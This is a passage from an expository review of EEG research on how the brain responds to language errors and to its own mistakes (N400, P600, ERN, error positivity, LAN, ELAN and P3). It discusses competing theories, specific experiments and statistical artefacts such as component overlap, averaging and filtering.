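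Unrelated words evoked a larger N400 than related ones, with average voltages of −0.98 and 1.23 microvolts. Plausibility had no significant effect on the N400. In the later period, implausible words evoked an average of 2.96 microvolts and plausible ones 1.81. This P600 effect was significant, but not strongly so (p = 0.03).

These results are hard to explain with either the competing-analyses explanation or the original monitoring theory. No exchange of roles makes it sensible to open a menu after leaving the restaurant, so both predict an N400 and no P600. A slip is not an obvious explanation either, because "left" does not resemble "sat down in". The experiment also found no difference in the N400, which is awkward for every explanation. The N400 usually shrinks as a word becomes more predictable, and half the people in a completion test chose "menu" when Markus had sat down, but only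 4% did when he had left. With about 18 usable recordings per person in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.

An earlier experiment by the same group compared the implausible "house door" with the plausible "menu" and found only an N400. Participants in that experiment judged plausibility, while those in the new study answered occasional questions about the content. The new study found both an N400 and, towards the back of the head, a P600. Delogu and colleagues think that the questions led to deeper reading and a P600 large enough to detect despite its overlap with the N400. They may be right, but they did not compare the two tasks within one experiment, and the sentences were not identical. They also found signs that the P600 was larger when readers had strongly expected "menu", which suggests that a failed prediction adds to it.

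The accounts also differ on whether the P600 is graded. If it reflects integration effort, it should grow steadily as a sentence becomes harder to interpret, as *The P600 as a continuous index of integration effort* (2023) argues. If it reflects a correction, it should vary with how likely the reader thinks a slip is, which depends on the available alternatives as well as on plausibility.

In *When a Man Says He Is Pregnant*, Wu and Cai (2024) studied sentences that make sense in themselves but not from a particular speaker. They recruited 64 native Mandarin speakers and analysed the recordings from 60. The participants listened to 80 sentences in computer-generated voices. Some sentences went against a social stereotype, as when a man says he is going to have a manicure. Others described something biologically impossible for the speaker, as when a man says "The first time I got pregnant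 I had a hard time". The control for each was the same sentence in a voice that suited it.

The social mismatches evoked an N400 effect of −0.89 microvolts between 300 and 600 milliseconds after the critical word began, and the negative voltage lasted until about 900 milliseconds. The biological mismatches evoked no significant N400 in the main analysis, but they did evoke a P600 of 1.43 microvolts between 600 and 1,000 milliseconds. The same pattern held for mismatches of gender and age, such as a child talking about age spots.

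Wu and Cai favour a noisy-channel explanation. A listener can, with some effort, accept that a man is having a manicure. A pregnant man is so implausible that the listener suspects an error and tries to correct it. The listener could decide that the word was wrong or that the speaker is a woman with a low voice, and the experiment doesn't show which.

They also measured openness, a personality trait that tends to go with less stereotyped thinking. More open listeners showed a smaller N400 to the social mismatches, but openness did not significantly predict the P600 to the biological ones. But in an analysis that treated each electrode separately, openness was also related to the early response to biological mismatches.

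The later monitoring theory can also explain much of this, because the biological mismatches were stronger. An unsuitable voice lowered plausibility ratings by 4.25 points on a seven-point scale for biological sentences and by 2.94 for social ones. Wu and Cai reply that ratings did not predict the size of either response among the social mismatches, so the brain's responses do not simply reflect implausibility. They acknowledge that this analysis may have lacked the statistical power to detect an effect.

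The retrieval–integration account has to rely more on overlap between the N400 and the P600 to explain these results. A mention of a manicure that doesn't suit the speaker should be somewhat hard to integrate, yet it evoked no P600, perhaps because a long N400 hid it. "Pregnant" in a man's voice evoked no N400, which a P600 that began early could have hidden.

The response to the same error can also depend on when the critical word arrives. The N400 at "arrested" in "the cop that the thief arrested" is sometimes small, although thieves do not arrest policemen. *The role of syntactic and semantic cues in preventing temporary illusions*, a study of 74 German speakers, found that readers can avoid this illusion if a neutral phrase such as "that evening" delays the verb, but are less able to if the delay contains cues that favour the usual roles. Readers apparently need time to work out who did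 what before this can affect the N400.

### Stages of processing or kinds of error

If Kim and Osterhout are right, the two responses still correspond to two kinds of error, but which response occurs depends on the kind of error the reader perceives. On their account, "devouring" evokes a P600 because the reader takes it for a wrong verb form. Error monitoring would then distinguish between types of error but sometimes misidentify the type.

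According to the monitoring theory, the P600 marks a conflict that prompts rechecking of the input. A wrong word ending, an absurd word or a mismatched picture can cause such a conflict, so the P600 does not identify the kind of error. Some researchers go further and regard it as a general response to notable events.

Noisy-channel accounts imply a distinction between errors that the reader can plausibly correct and oddities that the reader has to take literally. This differs from the distinction between grammar and meaning, since "The keys is on the table" and "an amusing antidote" are both errors that the reader can plausibly correct. *A unified information-theoretic model of EEG signatures of human language processing* makes a related division mathematically, by splitting a word's surprisal into one part for each response.

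The retrieval–integration account departs furthest from the idea that each response marks one type of error. Every word goes through retrieval and integration, and an error makes one or both stages harder. "Is" in "The keys is" and "devouring" in "The hearty meal was devouring" should both be easy to retrieve but hard to integrate, so both would evoke a P600 with little or no extra N400. Even perfect measurements of the two responses might not show which sentence had the grammar error.

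The results of Delogu and colleagues show that a double dissociation is not enough to establish separate signals for grammar and meaning. Relatedness changed the N400 without an overall effect on the P600, and plausibility changed the P600 without a significant effect on the N400, but every sentence was grammatical and both manipulations concerned meaning. A language model could produce a similar pattern if one layer related each word to its neighbours and a later layer computed who did what. Role reversals are therefore a useful test for a probe that seems to detect grammar errors. If the probe also responds to "The hearty meal was devouring", it may be detecting a difficulty that the two kinds of error share.

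## The brain's response to its own mistakes and to conflict

Researchers usually study the error-related negativity (ERN), the brain's response to a person's own mistake, with easy tasks under time pressure. In these tasks, people press wrong keys that they would have avoided with a little more time to think.

### From the letters to the wrong key

In the flanker task, a participant sees a row of letters such as SSHSS and has to identify the middle one by pressing, say, a left key for H and a right key for S. The outer letters, or flankers, correspond to the wrong key in SSHSS and to the correct key in HHHHH. Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen (2004), in *The Neural Basis of Error Detection*, had 16 students do a version with arrows instead of letters. The students pressed the wrong key on 18.7% of the rows with conflicting flankers and on 2.1% of the others.

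Their timings roughly show what happens after SSHSS appears. At first the flankers bias the participant towards the right key. On a correct trial, the H then outweighs them, and the participant presses the left key after about 420 milliseconds. At about 340 milliseconds, a negative wave called the N2 peaks over the front and centre of the scalp, and it is larger for conflicting rows than for uniform ones.

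When participants make a mistake, they press the right-hand key after only about 310 milliseconds, before the N2 normally peaks. The ERN begins around the time of the press, often slightly before it. In this experiment it peaked 56 milliseconds after the press, over the same part of the scalp as the N2. The error positivity, a positive wave towards the back of the head, follows roughly 200 to 400 milliseconds after the mistake.

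Falkenstein, Hohnsbein and colleagues were among the first to describe the ERN, in *Effects of crossmodal divided attention on late ERP components* (1991). People in their study responded with either hand to sights and sounds. In *A Neural System for Error Detection and Compensation* (1993), Gehring, Goss and colleagues found that the ERN was larger when people aimed for accuracy than when they aimed for speed, and that it accompanied attempts to compensate for the mistake.

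### Three explanations of the ERN

According to the mismatch account, the brain compares the response a person made with the one they should have made, and the ERN marks a difference between them. In *Updating the relationship of the Ne/ERN to task-related behavior*, LoTemplio, Lopes and colleagues (2023) ask why the brain makes the wrong response if it has the correct one available. The usual answer is that the correct response becomes available slightly too late. A person in a hurry presses a key based on partial information, and the brain continues processing the letters afterwards. Rabbitt and Vyas found that people corrected more of their errors when the stimulus stayed visible for longer, which fits this explanation.

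Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, started from the observation that people concentrate harder when a task becomes difficult, so something in the brain has to register the difficulty. They proposed that the brain monitors for conflict between responses and adjusts attention to match. The likely site is the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. This area is active when people make errors and also when they override a habit, for instance by naming the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green. Yeung and colleagues applied the idea to the ERN, proposing that the correct response becomes active while the wrong one is still active, and that the ERN reflects the competition between them.

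Holroyd and Coles (2002), in *The Neural Basis of Human Error Processing*, regard the ERN as a learning signal. Certain nerve cells release more dopamine when events turn out better than expected and less when they turn out worse. They propose that a mistake causes a drop in dopamine, which produces the ERN in the anterior cingulate cortex and helps to train that region. They cite an experiment in which people pressed a button when they thought one second had passed. A message after the button press saying that the estimate was wrong evoked a similar negative wave.

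Other theories explain the ERN by the emotional or motivational importance of a mistake, as *A network analysis of affective and motivational individual differences and error monitoring* notes. These theories are compatible with several views of how the brain detects the mistake.

### How conflict can reveal a mistake

Yeung and colleagues measure conflict with a formula from the theory of neural networks:

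conflict = −Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j w_ij

Here a_i is the activation of response *i*, with values below zero counted as zero, and w_ij is the strength of the connection between responses *i* and *j*. The connection is negative when the two responses inhibit each other. With two responses and a connection of −k, the formula gives 2k × a_1 × a_2, so conflict is proportional to the product of the two activations.

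If the correct key has an activation of 0.9 and the wrong key 0.1, the product is 0.09. If both have an activation of 0.5, the product is 0.25. If both have an activation of only 0.1, the product is 0.01, so there is hardly any conflict. The measure therefore distinguishes cases where both responses are strongly activated from cases where neither is.

The timing of the conflict matters as much as its size. The invented numbers below follow one correct and one wrong response to SSHSS.

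| Moment | Correct trial: correct key, wrong key | Product | Error trial: correct key, wrong key | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms before the press | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.05 |
| At the press | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 80 ms after the press | 1.0, 0 | 0 | 0.6, 0.7 | 0.42 |

Conflict at the moment of the press is the same on both trials, so it does not show which key was correct. After a correct press, further processing of the H strengthens the chosen response and suppresses its rival, but after a wrong press it activates the rival. A rule that signalled an error whenever the product exceeded 0.2 after a press would therefore catch this mistake. The rule needs only the two activations and the time of the press, with no stored correct answer to compare with the response.

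Yeung and colleagues tested such a rule on a simulated network that does the flanker task and sometimes responds too early because of random noise. In one simulation of 1,000 trials, the network made 90 errors. A threshold that caught 75% of them also gave false alarms on 4.5% of the correct trials. Correct trials were so much more common than errors that this low rate still produced 41 false alarms, compared with 68 errors caught.

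The false alarms arose because some conflict lingers briefly after a correct response. When the rule ignored roughly the first 100 milliseconds after the press, the best threshold caught 95% of the errors, and fewer than 3% of its signals were false. People in Rabbitt's experiments reported 80 to 95% of their errors, and 7 to 9% of their reports were false. The simulation shows that conflict could be enough to detect errors this well, but it doesn't show that people detect them this way.

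The rule works only if the correct answer becomes active after the response, so it cannot detect a sincerely held false belief. *Electrophysiological correlates of monitoring in typing with and without visual feedback* (Pinet and Nozari, 2020) cites studies in which the ERN was absent because the stimulus was too brief for people to analyse or because no correct response was available. These results fit both the conflict account and the mismatch account, which needs a correct response for its comparison.

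### Testing the explanations

If conflict produces both the N2 and the ERN, the two waves should come from the same part of the brain and differ in timing. Yeung and colleagues found that the waves had very similar distributions over the scalp, with a correlation of 0.80 across electrodes. Their estimated sources lay 1.1 centimetres apart, well within the usual uncertainty of such estimates. The N2 peaked 88 milliseconds before a correct press and the ERN 56 milliseconds after a wrong one, a gap of 144 milliseconds. The simulated network produced the same gap, although the researchers had not adjusted it to fit these recordings. However, it did not reproduce how much larger the ERN was than the N2.

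The mismatch account has trouble explaining the N2, which appears before a correct response, when there is no mistake to detect. It also has trouble explaining why the ERN starts so early. In the simulation, the ERN begins while the wrong response is still more active than the correct one, and recordings of brain activity related to hand movements suggest the same. If the brain takes the most active response to be the intended one, it should find no mismatch at that point.

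Holroyd and Coles tested the learning account by making one target letter four times as common as the other. People made errors on nearly 70% of trials when the rare letter appeared among common ones, but on fewer than 5% when the common letter appeared among rare ones. If a correct response counts as 1 and an error as 0, people should expect about 0.3 in the harder condition and 0.95 in the easier one. An error therefore falls much further below expectation in the easier condition, and the ERN was larger there, as the learning account predicts.

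Yeung and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a network that doesn't compute expectations. They biased it towards the common letter and the common response. After a wrong response to the rare letter, this bias held back the correct response, so there was little conflict. The result therefore doesn't favor either account.

The wave after bad news about one's performance looks like better evidence for the learning account, since responses don't have to be competing when the news arrives. However, later research described by LoTemplio and colleagues suggests that this wave mostly reflects a positive response to good news that is weaker or missing after bad news. The evidence that dopamine produces the ERN is also mixed.

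Some studies also find a smaller negative wave after correct responses, at about the same time as the ERN, and it tends to be larger when the flankers conflict. Yeung and colleagues acknowledge that their conflict model cannot explain this wave as it stands, although the wave seems to favour the conflict account. In their simulation, conflict is almost gone after a correct response. They suggest that the wave may come from a judgement about the timing of the response or from overlap with brain activity evoked by the stimulus.

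On some correct trials, the muscles of the wrong hand twitch before the person presses the correct key. Another possibility, discussed by LoTemplio and colleagues, is that the small negative wave is an ordinary ERN to this partial error, which both the mismatch and the conflict accounts could explain. Other studies find no such wave.

In two experiments, making the task harder reduced the error-related negativity (ERN) but increased the smaller wave that follows correct responses. Some researchers conclude that the smaller wave reflects conflict and the ERN reflects error detection, but a single conflict process could produce both changes. If the stimulus is hard to identify, the correct response may gain strength slowly after an error, which would reduce conflict. After a correct response, the wrong one may stay active, which would increase conflict.

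The conflict account can accommodate different effects of speed pressure on the ERN, because its prediction depends on how that pressure affects attention and the threshold for responding, neither of which researchers can observe directly. Yeung and colleagues explained the larger ERN under instructions to be accurate by assuming that people focus more sharply on the middle letter, which helps the correct response recover after an error. An earlier simulation of a different task predicted a smaller ERN under less speed pressure. *Error awareness as evidence accumulation* tested this prediction and found no reliable difference in the ERN, although the error positivity did change.

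LoTemplio and colleagues think error detection and conflict may both contribute to the ERN, perhaps under different conditions. The conflict account links the ERN to the N2 most successfully, but it has not replaced the competing accounts.

### The error positivity and awareness

People can correct a mistake before they know they have made one. In Rabbitt's experiments, corrections took about 250 milliseconds on average and sometimes came within 20 milliseconds of the error. Pressing a separate key to report an error took about 700 milliseconds.

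*Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) describes an experiment in which people had to look away from a spot that appeared on a screen. They often glanced at the spot first and then corrected themselves, but they noticed only about half of these glances. The error-related negativity (ERN), a brain response to mistakes, was equally large whether or not they noticed, while another such response, the error positivity, appeared clearly only when they did. They also adjusted their later behaviour only after mistakes they had noticed.

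This counts against the idea that the ERN is a conscious emotional reaction to a mistake, though an unconscious reaction remains possible. It also fits the conflict account, because people corrected all the glances and a correction requires a competing response. However, LoTemplio and colleagues cite some studies in which the ERN did vary with awareness.

In another experiment that Yeung and Summerfield discuss, people judged the brightness of images under time pressure and then said whether each judgement had been correct. Payments encouraged them to report errors either freely or cautiously. The size of the error positivity, but not of the ERN, closely followed their reports. The error positivity varied by degrees rather than being all-or-nothing, which suggests that it reflects how confident people are that they were wrong.

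### Mistakes in typing and speech

The ERN also appears when people make mistakes in language, for example when they name pictures or say tongue twisters. In speech, researchers have difficulty timing a brain recording to a single wrong sound, and speakers can hear themselves even through loud noise. Pinet and Nozari therefore studied typing, in which each letter has an exact time and an experimenter can hide the text.

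The analysis covered 16 skilled typists, who heard 352 nouns of seven or eight letters and had to type each one within two seconds. For half the words, the letters appeared on the screen as usual. For the others, the screen showed nothing until the end of the trial. The typists could still correct themselves, and before seeing the result they said whether they thought they had made a mistake.

The typists corrected 42% of their errors when they could see the text. When they could not, they corrected only 9% but reported 54% afterwards. They evidently noticed many mistakes they did not correct, perhaps because it is hard to go back to the right letter without seeing the word.

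Keystrokes came about 130 milliseconds apart, so the brain responses to neighbouring letters overlapped. Pinet and Nozari therefore subtracted the response to correct keystrokes from the response to wrong ones at the same position in the word. With the text hidden, wrong keystrokes evoked an error-related negativity (ERN) that averaged −1.2 microvolts over the first 100 milliseconds. The ERN also appeared for errors that the typists did not report, whereas the error positivity appeared only for errors that they reported.

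When the typists could see their text, the pattern reversed. Their errors evoked a clear error positivity but no clear ERN, even though the typists corrected far more of them. Pinet and Nozari had not predicted this, and they cautiously suggest that typists rely less on internal monitoring when they can check the screen.

When the hidden words appeared, mistyped ones evoked another negative wave about 300 milliseconds later, whether or not the typists had already noticed the error. A later positive wave was somewhat larger for errors they had missed, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

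Pinet and Nozari conclude that language production uses general-purpose monitoring, because typing errors evoke the same responses as mistakes in simple key-pressing tasks. The results make a language-only monitor unlikely, but they are less informative about how the monitoring works, since the mismatch and conflict accounts could both apply to typing. Typing is also a series of key presses, so the ERN might reflect a misplaced finger rather than a spelling mistake. Picture-naming studies help distinguish these explanations, because they find an ERN when no keys are pressed.

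General-purpose monitoring can still distinguish between kinds of error. Pinet and Nozari cite research on people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. Some of them detect their wrong words better than their wrong sounds, and others show the reverse. This would make sense if the brain applied the same procedure separately to words and to sounds. The location of a conflict would then indicate which kind of error had occurred.

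### Why the ERN does not belong with the N400 and the P600

The N400 and the P600 differ in the kind of difficulty a word causes, whereas the ERN differs from both in whose behaviour went wrong. The three responses therefore don't correspond to separate categories of meaning errors, grammar errors and one's own errors. For example, a writer who means to type "The keys are" but types "The keys is" may produce an ERN at the wrong keystroke, and somebody who reads the sentence later may produce a P600 at "is" in response to the same grammar error.

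The ERN also reveals little about what the mistake was. Errors with the hands, feet and eyes all evoke it. In one experiment that Holroyd and Coles describe, people responded with two fingers on each hand, and the ERN was largest when they used both the wrong hand and the wrong finger. Its size reflected how much the response differed from the correct one.

An experiment by Logan and Crump, which Pinet and Nozari discuss, shows that people can monitor their actions separately from the text they produce. The experimenters secretly inserted errors into the words typists saw on their screens. The typists accepted some of these errors as their own, but they slowed down only after mistakes they had really made.

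## Disputes over whether the brain responses are separate

Researchers have disputed much of the evidence that the N400 and the P600 are separate responses, and some doubt that the P600 has much to do with language. A scalp recording combines signals from many brain processes, and experimenters then average it over sentences and people, both of which can make the results misleading.

### When one component hides another

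Overlap can hide an N400 as easily as it can hide a P600. Suppose an odd word evokes both, and the experimenters average the voltage over a fixed window, as is usual, here 300 to 500 milliseconds. The table gives invented voltages in microvolts for a P600 that begins early and one that begins late.

| Time after the word | N400 alone | Early P600 alone | Recorded | Late P600 alone | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
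| 300 ms | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 400 ms | −3 | 2 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| 500 ms | −2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 700 ms | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The N400 averages −2 over the window whether the P600 is early or late. With the late P600, the recorded average is −1.7, and the experimenters report an N400 followed by a P600. With the early P600, the recorded average is +0.3, and they report only a P600. In the early case, the N400 is visible on its own only at 300 milliseconds, before the P600 begins, which is why Kuperberg and colleagues checked that early period for an N400 to sentences in which eggs eat.

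Brouwer and Crocker give two reasons to think that overlap distorts real recordings. One is that unexpected but sensible words evoke a smaller N400 than absurd words, so they should hide less of the P600. In Van Petten and Luka's review, a late positive effect appeared in 18 of 27 comparisons involving unexpected but sensible words, but in only a third of those involving absurd words. The comparison is imperfect because the late effect after sensible words tends to appear towards the front of the head, and the P600 towards the back.

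The other reason is a pair of experiments by Kolk, Chwilla and colleagues (2003), in *Structure and limited capacity in verbal working memory*. When people judged whether sentences were acceptable, absurd words evoked an N400 and a P600, while role reversals such as a fox hunting poachers evoked only a P600. Without the judgement, role reversals still evoked a P600 but absurd words no longer did. This would be expected if dropping the judgement weakened every P600 and the N400 to absurd words then hid the weakened P600.

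In a 2019 experiment by Delogu, Brouwer and Crocker, people read that John had left a restaurant or entered an apartment, and then opened the menu. Both stories are implausible, but only the first evoked a P600. The second evoked only an N400, since menus have little to do with apartments. A more direct test is to hold the N400 constant. *When components collide* (Delogu, Brouwer and Crocker, 2021) compared plausible and implausible words that were equally unrelated to the preceding text, so both evoked a large N400. This time the implausible words also evoked a P600.

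A missing wave is therefore weak evidence that a process did not occur. Researchers who claim that a wave was hidden still need independent evidence of it. Brouwer and Crocker suggest looking at brain rhythms, because one study found that the P600 comes with changes in the strength of particular frequencies. If those changes appeared without a visible P600, they would support the claim that an N400 was hiding it.

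### Averages over people

Many studies of grammar errors report a negative wave, called the left anterior negativity (LAN), over the left front of the head roughly 300 to 500 milliseconds after the word and before the P600. It occurs at about the same time as the N400, so it would give grammar errors an early response of their own. Molinaro, Barber and Carreiras (2011), in *Grammatical agreement processing in reading*, propose that it marks the moment a reader detects a mismatch such as "The keys is". However, many experiments do not find it.

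In *ERPs reveal individual differences in morphosyntactic processing*, Tanner and van Hell (2014) recorded brain responses from 40 English speakers reading sentences such as "The winner of the big trophy are". The group average showed a left anterior negativity (LAN) and then a P600, but the individual recordings looked different. *On the left anterior negativity (LAN) in electrophysiological studies of morphosyntactic agreement* (Tanner, 2015) reports that 9 of the 40 had a mainly negative response and 31 a mainly positive one. The negative response was an ordinary N400 over the centre of the head, and the positive one was a P600 that was stronger on the right.

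Averaging these two groups together can create a LAN. Suppose the N400s contribute −1 microvolt to the group average on both sides of the head, and the early part of the P600s contributes +1 on the right and nothing on the left. The group average is then −1 on the left and 0 on the right, a left-sided negative wave that no individual produced.

Molinaro and colleagues had two objections to this kind of explanation. The first concerned the reference electrode, whose voltage is subtracted from that of every other electrode in an EEG. A LAN appeared in 8 of the 10 studies that used the bones behind both ears as the reference, but in 4 of the 11 that used only the left one. Molinaro and colleagues suspected that using the left reference subtracts the LAN away. Tanner recalculated the same recordings with each reference and found almost no difference.

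The second objection was that if some people respond with an N400 and others with a P600, a few studies should by chance have recruited mostly N400 responders and found only an N400, but hardly any have. Tanner simulated this by drawing 100,000 random samples of each size from the 40 participants. A P600 was statistically significant in 90% of samples of ten people and 99% of samples of fifteen. A study that finds only an N400 should therefore be very rare, because so many people in the population are P600-dominant.

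This shows that a LAN can be an artefact of averaging, but not that every LAN is one. *Verbing nouns and nouning verbs* (Fromont, Steinhauer and Royle, 2020) cites an analysis of 80 people in which Caffarra and colleagues found a LAN in 55% of individual participants and an N400 in 25%.

Molinaro and colleagues suggest that the response depends on how a language marks the error. On their account, a wrong ending, as in "she walk", tends to produce a LAN, while a wrong whole word, as in "the keys is", tends to produce something closer to an N400. *Robust neurocognitive individual differences in grammatical agreement processing* tests both kinds of marking in 114 English speakers. Their responses again ranged from N400-dominant to P600-dominant, and the range was similar for both kinds of marking. This similarity is some evidence against the suggestion, at least for English.

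### Whether the N400 and the P600 trade off

Among Tanner's 40 participants, those with larger N400 effects had smaller P600 effects, with a correlation of −0.59. Coderre and Cohn (2023), in *Individual differences in the neural dynamics of visual narrative comprehension*, found a stronger correlation of −0.76. They combined 12 experiments in which 286 people looked at comic strips and other picture stories, some with panels that were out of order or did not fit. This trade-off might mean that people deal with errors either by relying on memory for words and images or by working out the structure.

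There is a duller explanation. Both studies define the effects so that a larger number means a stronger response:

N = early voltage for correct items − early voltage for errors

P = late voltage for errors − late voltage for correct items

Now suppose that nobody has a separate N400 or P600. Errors simply shift each person's voltage by some amount *d*, which lasts through both windows. Then N = −d + u and P = d + v, where u and v are independent measurement noise. If u and v are equally variable, the correlation between N and P is

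−var(d) / (var(d) + var(u))

If the shifts have three times the variance of the noise, the correlation is −0.75, even though there is only one response and therefore no trade-off. Coderre and Cohn acknowledge that something like this may have happened. Most participants with large N400 effects had negative P600 effects, which suggests one long negative wave spanning both time windows.

Fromont and colleagues examined the problem using recordings from 36 French speakers who read words of the wrong grammatical category, words that did not fit the meaning, and words with both faults. They first measured the two waves at the same electrodes, in time windows 50 milliseconds apart. They then used partly different electrodes and moved the second window later, widening the gap to 300 milliseconds.

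| Error | Correlation, windows 50 ms apart | Correlation, windows 300 ms apart |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical category | −0.61 | −0.30 |
| Meaning | −0.55 | −0.54 |
| Both | −0.32 | −0.09 |

With the wider gap between windows, the two correlations involving grammar errors shrank and neither was significant. But the correlation for errors of meaning hardly changed, so the closeness of the windows cannot fully explain the results. Most participants responded to the category errors with both waves. The sample was too small to rule out a trade-off for grammar errors. With 36 people, an observed correlation of −0.30 is compatible with true values from about −0.57 to 0.03.

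A trade-off between people would not show what happens in one person's brain at one word. Aurnhammer, Crocker and Brouwer (2023), in *Single-trial neurodynamics reveal N400 and P600 coupling in language comprehension*, analysed 2,027 single trials from 40 people who read German sentences about a lumberjack who either sharpened or ate an axe. They correlated the voltages of the two responses. Because the N400 is negative and the P600 is positive, a negative correlation means that a larger N400 goes with a larger P600. The raw correlation was +0.67, largely because slow drifts raised or lowered the voltage throughout a trial. After they statistically removed each trial's average voltage, the correlation was −0.49.

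Part of that reversal may come from the correction. If a trial's average is fixed, a low voltage at one moment requires higher voltages at others. For pure noise that is independent from moment to moment, the expected correlation is

−√(ab / ((T − a)(T − b)))

where *a* and *b* are the lengths of the two windows and *T* is the length of the trial. With windows of 200 and 400 milliseconds in a trial of 1,200, this is −0.32. Aurnhammer and colleagues also used a more flexible regression, which gave the same pattern for sensible and for absurd sentences, but they say that they could not measure how much correlated noise remained. Large N400s and large P600s probably do occur on the same trials, though the link may be weaker than −0.49 suggests.

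### Effects that come from the experiment

Some studies report an even earlier response to grammar errors, called the early left anterior negativity, or ELAN. It appears about 150 milliseconds after a word of the wrong category, such as a verb where the sentence needs a noun. The ELAN is the main evidence for Angela Friederici's theory that the brain identifies a word's category before it processes its meaning.

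Much of the support comes from comparing German sentences such as "Die Bluse wurde am gebügelt" ("The blouse was on the ironed") with controls such as "Die Bluse wurde oft gebügelt" ("The blouse was often ironed"). Steinhauer and Drury (2012), in *On the early left-anterior negativity (ELAN) in syntax studies*, point out that the word before "gebügelt" differs between the two sentences. The difference matters because researchers usually set the average voltage just before the critical word to zero, a step called baseline correction.

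Suppose the voltage is −2 microvolts after "oft" in the correct sentence and 0 after "am" in the faulty one, because content words evoke a larger N400 than words like "am", and that both voltages are 0 shortly after "gebügelt" appears. Baseline correction adds 2 to the whole recording for the correct sentence and nothing to the one for the faulty sentence. The faulty sentence then appears 2 microvolts more negative almost from the start of "gebügelt". This looks like a very early response to the error, although the brain responded to "gebügelt" the same way both times.

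Steinhauer and Drury also dispute the claim that the prefix "ge-" reveals the error, since the sentence could still continue "am gebügelten Jackett befestigt" ("pinned to the ironed jacket"). Fewer than half of the studies they reviewed found an ELAN.

Fromont and colleagues designed their French sentences to avoid these problems. "Elles osent le plaquer" means "They dare to tackle him", and "Elles ôtent le crapaud" means "They remove the toad". Swapping the last words makes both sentences ungrammatical beyond repair. The swapped word always follows "le", and the same nouns and verbs appear in correct and faulty sentences. An earlier sentence about hockey or a swamp determined whether the word made sense in context.

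They found no difference between correct and faulty sentences from 100 to 300 milliseconds. After that, category errors evoked an N400 of −0.91 microvolts, errors of meaning −1.31, and double errors −1.86. If the two single-error effects added exactly, double errors would evoke −2.22, but the shortfall was not significant (p = 0.1). The P600 was large after category errors, small after errors of meaning, and about as large after double errors as after category errors alone, so its effects did not add in the same way.

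These results contradict the theory that a word of the wrong category blocks the processing of meaning. Fromont and colleagues also cite a replication with the original German sentences and almost 200 people, which found an N400 to double errors. The absence of an ELAN is less conclusive, because defenders of the ELAN say it appears more reliably in speech than in reading. The N400 is also hard to interpret, because a reader who expects "plaquer" and meets "crapaud" sees a different word as well as a different category, and the different word could account for the N400.

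Filtering a recording can also create false effects. A high-pass filter removes slow drifts, essentially by subtracting from the voltage at each moment a weighted average of the voltages around it. If a large P600 begins at 500 milliseconds, the average around 400 milliseconds is already positive, say +1, although the true voltage there is still 0. The filtered voltage is then −1, which looks like a small N400.

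Tanner, Morgan-Short and Luck (2015) showed this with real recordings in *How inappropriate high-pass filters can produce artifactual effects and incorrect conclusions in ERP studies of language and cognition*. Before filtering, errors of meaning evoked an N400 and grammar errors a P600. Filters with a cutoff of 0.3 hertz or higher added a false N400 before the P600 and a false positive wave before the N400. A laboratory that used such a filter could mistake the false N400 for evidence that grammar errors disturb the processing of meaning.

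### Whether the P600 is a general response to notable events

Schacht and colleagues found that the P600 can disappear when readers do not have to judge whether sentences are correct. The P300, or P3, also depends on the task. It is strongest for rare events that a person is looking out for, and experimenters usually evoke it with an oddball task, in which people respond to an occasional target among many other stimuli.

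The P600 and the P3 are both positive waves, largest towards the back of the head, and their timing follows the person's reaction more closely than the stimulus. Some researchers therefore think that the P600 is a P3 that comes late because a grammar error takes longer to recognise than a letter on a screen. If so, a P600 would show that the reader had noticed something important, but not what it was.

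Sassenhagen and Fiebach (2019), in *Finding the P3 in the P600*, trained a classifier to recognise oddball targets from EEG recordings and then tested it on responses to sentences. It distinguished grammar errors from correct words about as well as a classifier trained on grammar errors did. They replicated the result in a second experiment that used responses to faces and to errors of meaning as comparisons. Transfer tests in language models use the same logic. However, the scalp blurs the signals, so different sources in the brain could still produce patterns that a classifier cannot tell apart.

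Contier, Wartenburger and colleagues (2026), in *No Effect of Continuous Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation on the P3*, tested whether the P3 and P600 share a cause in noradrenaline, a chemical that the brain releases in response to important events. Forty German speakers did an oddball task and judged sentences in two sessions a week apart. In one session, they received mild electrical stimulation of the vagus nerve through the ear, which may raise noradrenaline. In the other, the current went to the earlobe, where it should have no such effect. The stimulation changed neither the P3 nor the P600, nor did it change two indirect measures of noradrenaline, an enzyme in saliva and resting pupil size. The stimulation may not have raised noradrenaline at all, in which case the experiment does not test whether the two responses share this cause.

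In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Contier and colleagues found that participants with a larger P3 effect also had a larger P600 effect to grammar errors (β = 0.412, p = 0.005), even when the two measurements came from different sessions. The P3 effect did not predict the P600 effect to errors of meaning (β = 0.085, p = 0.385).

The data fit both the view that only the P600 to grammar errors is a P3 and the view that one process produces both P600 effects but responds less to errors of meaning. The slope for errors of meaning, 0.085, is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which is consistent with the first view. It is also close to what the second view predicts. Errors of meaning raised the late voltage by only 0.98 microvolts, compared with 4.20 for grammar errors. If the slopes are in microvolts per microvolt, a single process should make the slope for errors of meaning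 smaller in the same proportion, at 0.412 × 0.98 / 4.20, or about 0.10. Contier and colleagues also suggest that the P600 to errors of meaning may have been too small to reveal a relationship.

The French experiment gives some support to the idea that category errors and errors of meaning share a late process. People with a large P600 to one also tended to have a large P600 to the other (r = 0.73), while the correlation for the N400 was 0.30 and not significant. The sentences that participants rated least acceptable also evoked the largest P600s.

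There is also evidence that the responses are separate. Contier and colleagues cite an experiment in which a P600 appeared although people made no explicit decision about the sentences. *Lexical meaning, grammatical meaning, and formal-syntactic rules* compares three errors: "I arrived in a button last week", "I arrived in a London last week" and "I arrived in a cities last week". All three evoked late positive waves, but the waves differed in timing, size and distribution over the scalp. A general response could vary in timing and size if some errors are easier to notice than others, but the differences in distribution are harder to explain. Overlap with an N400 might account for them for "button", but "London" and "cities" evoked no N400.

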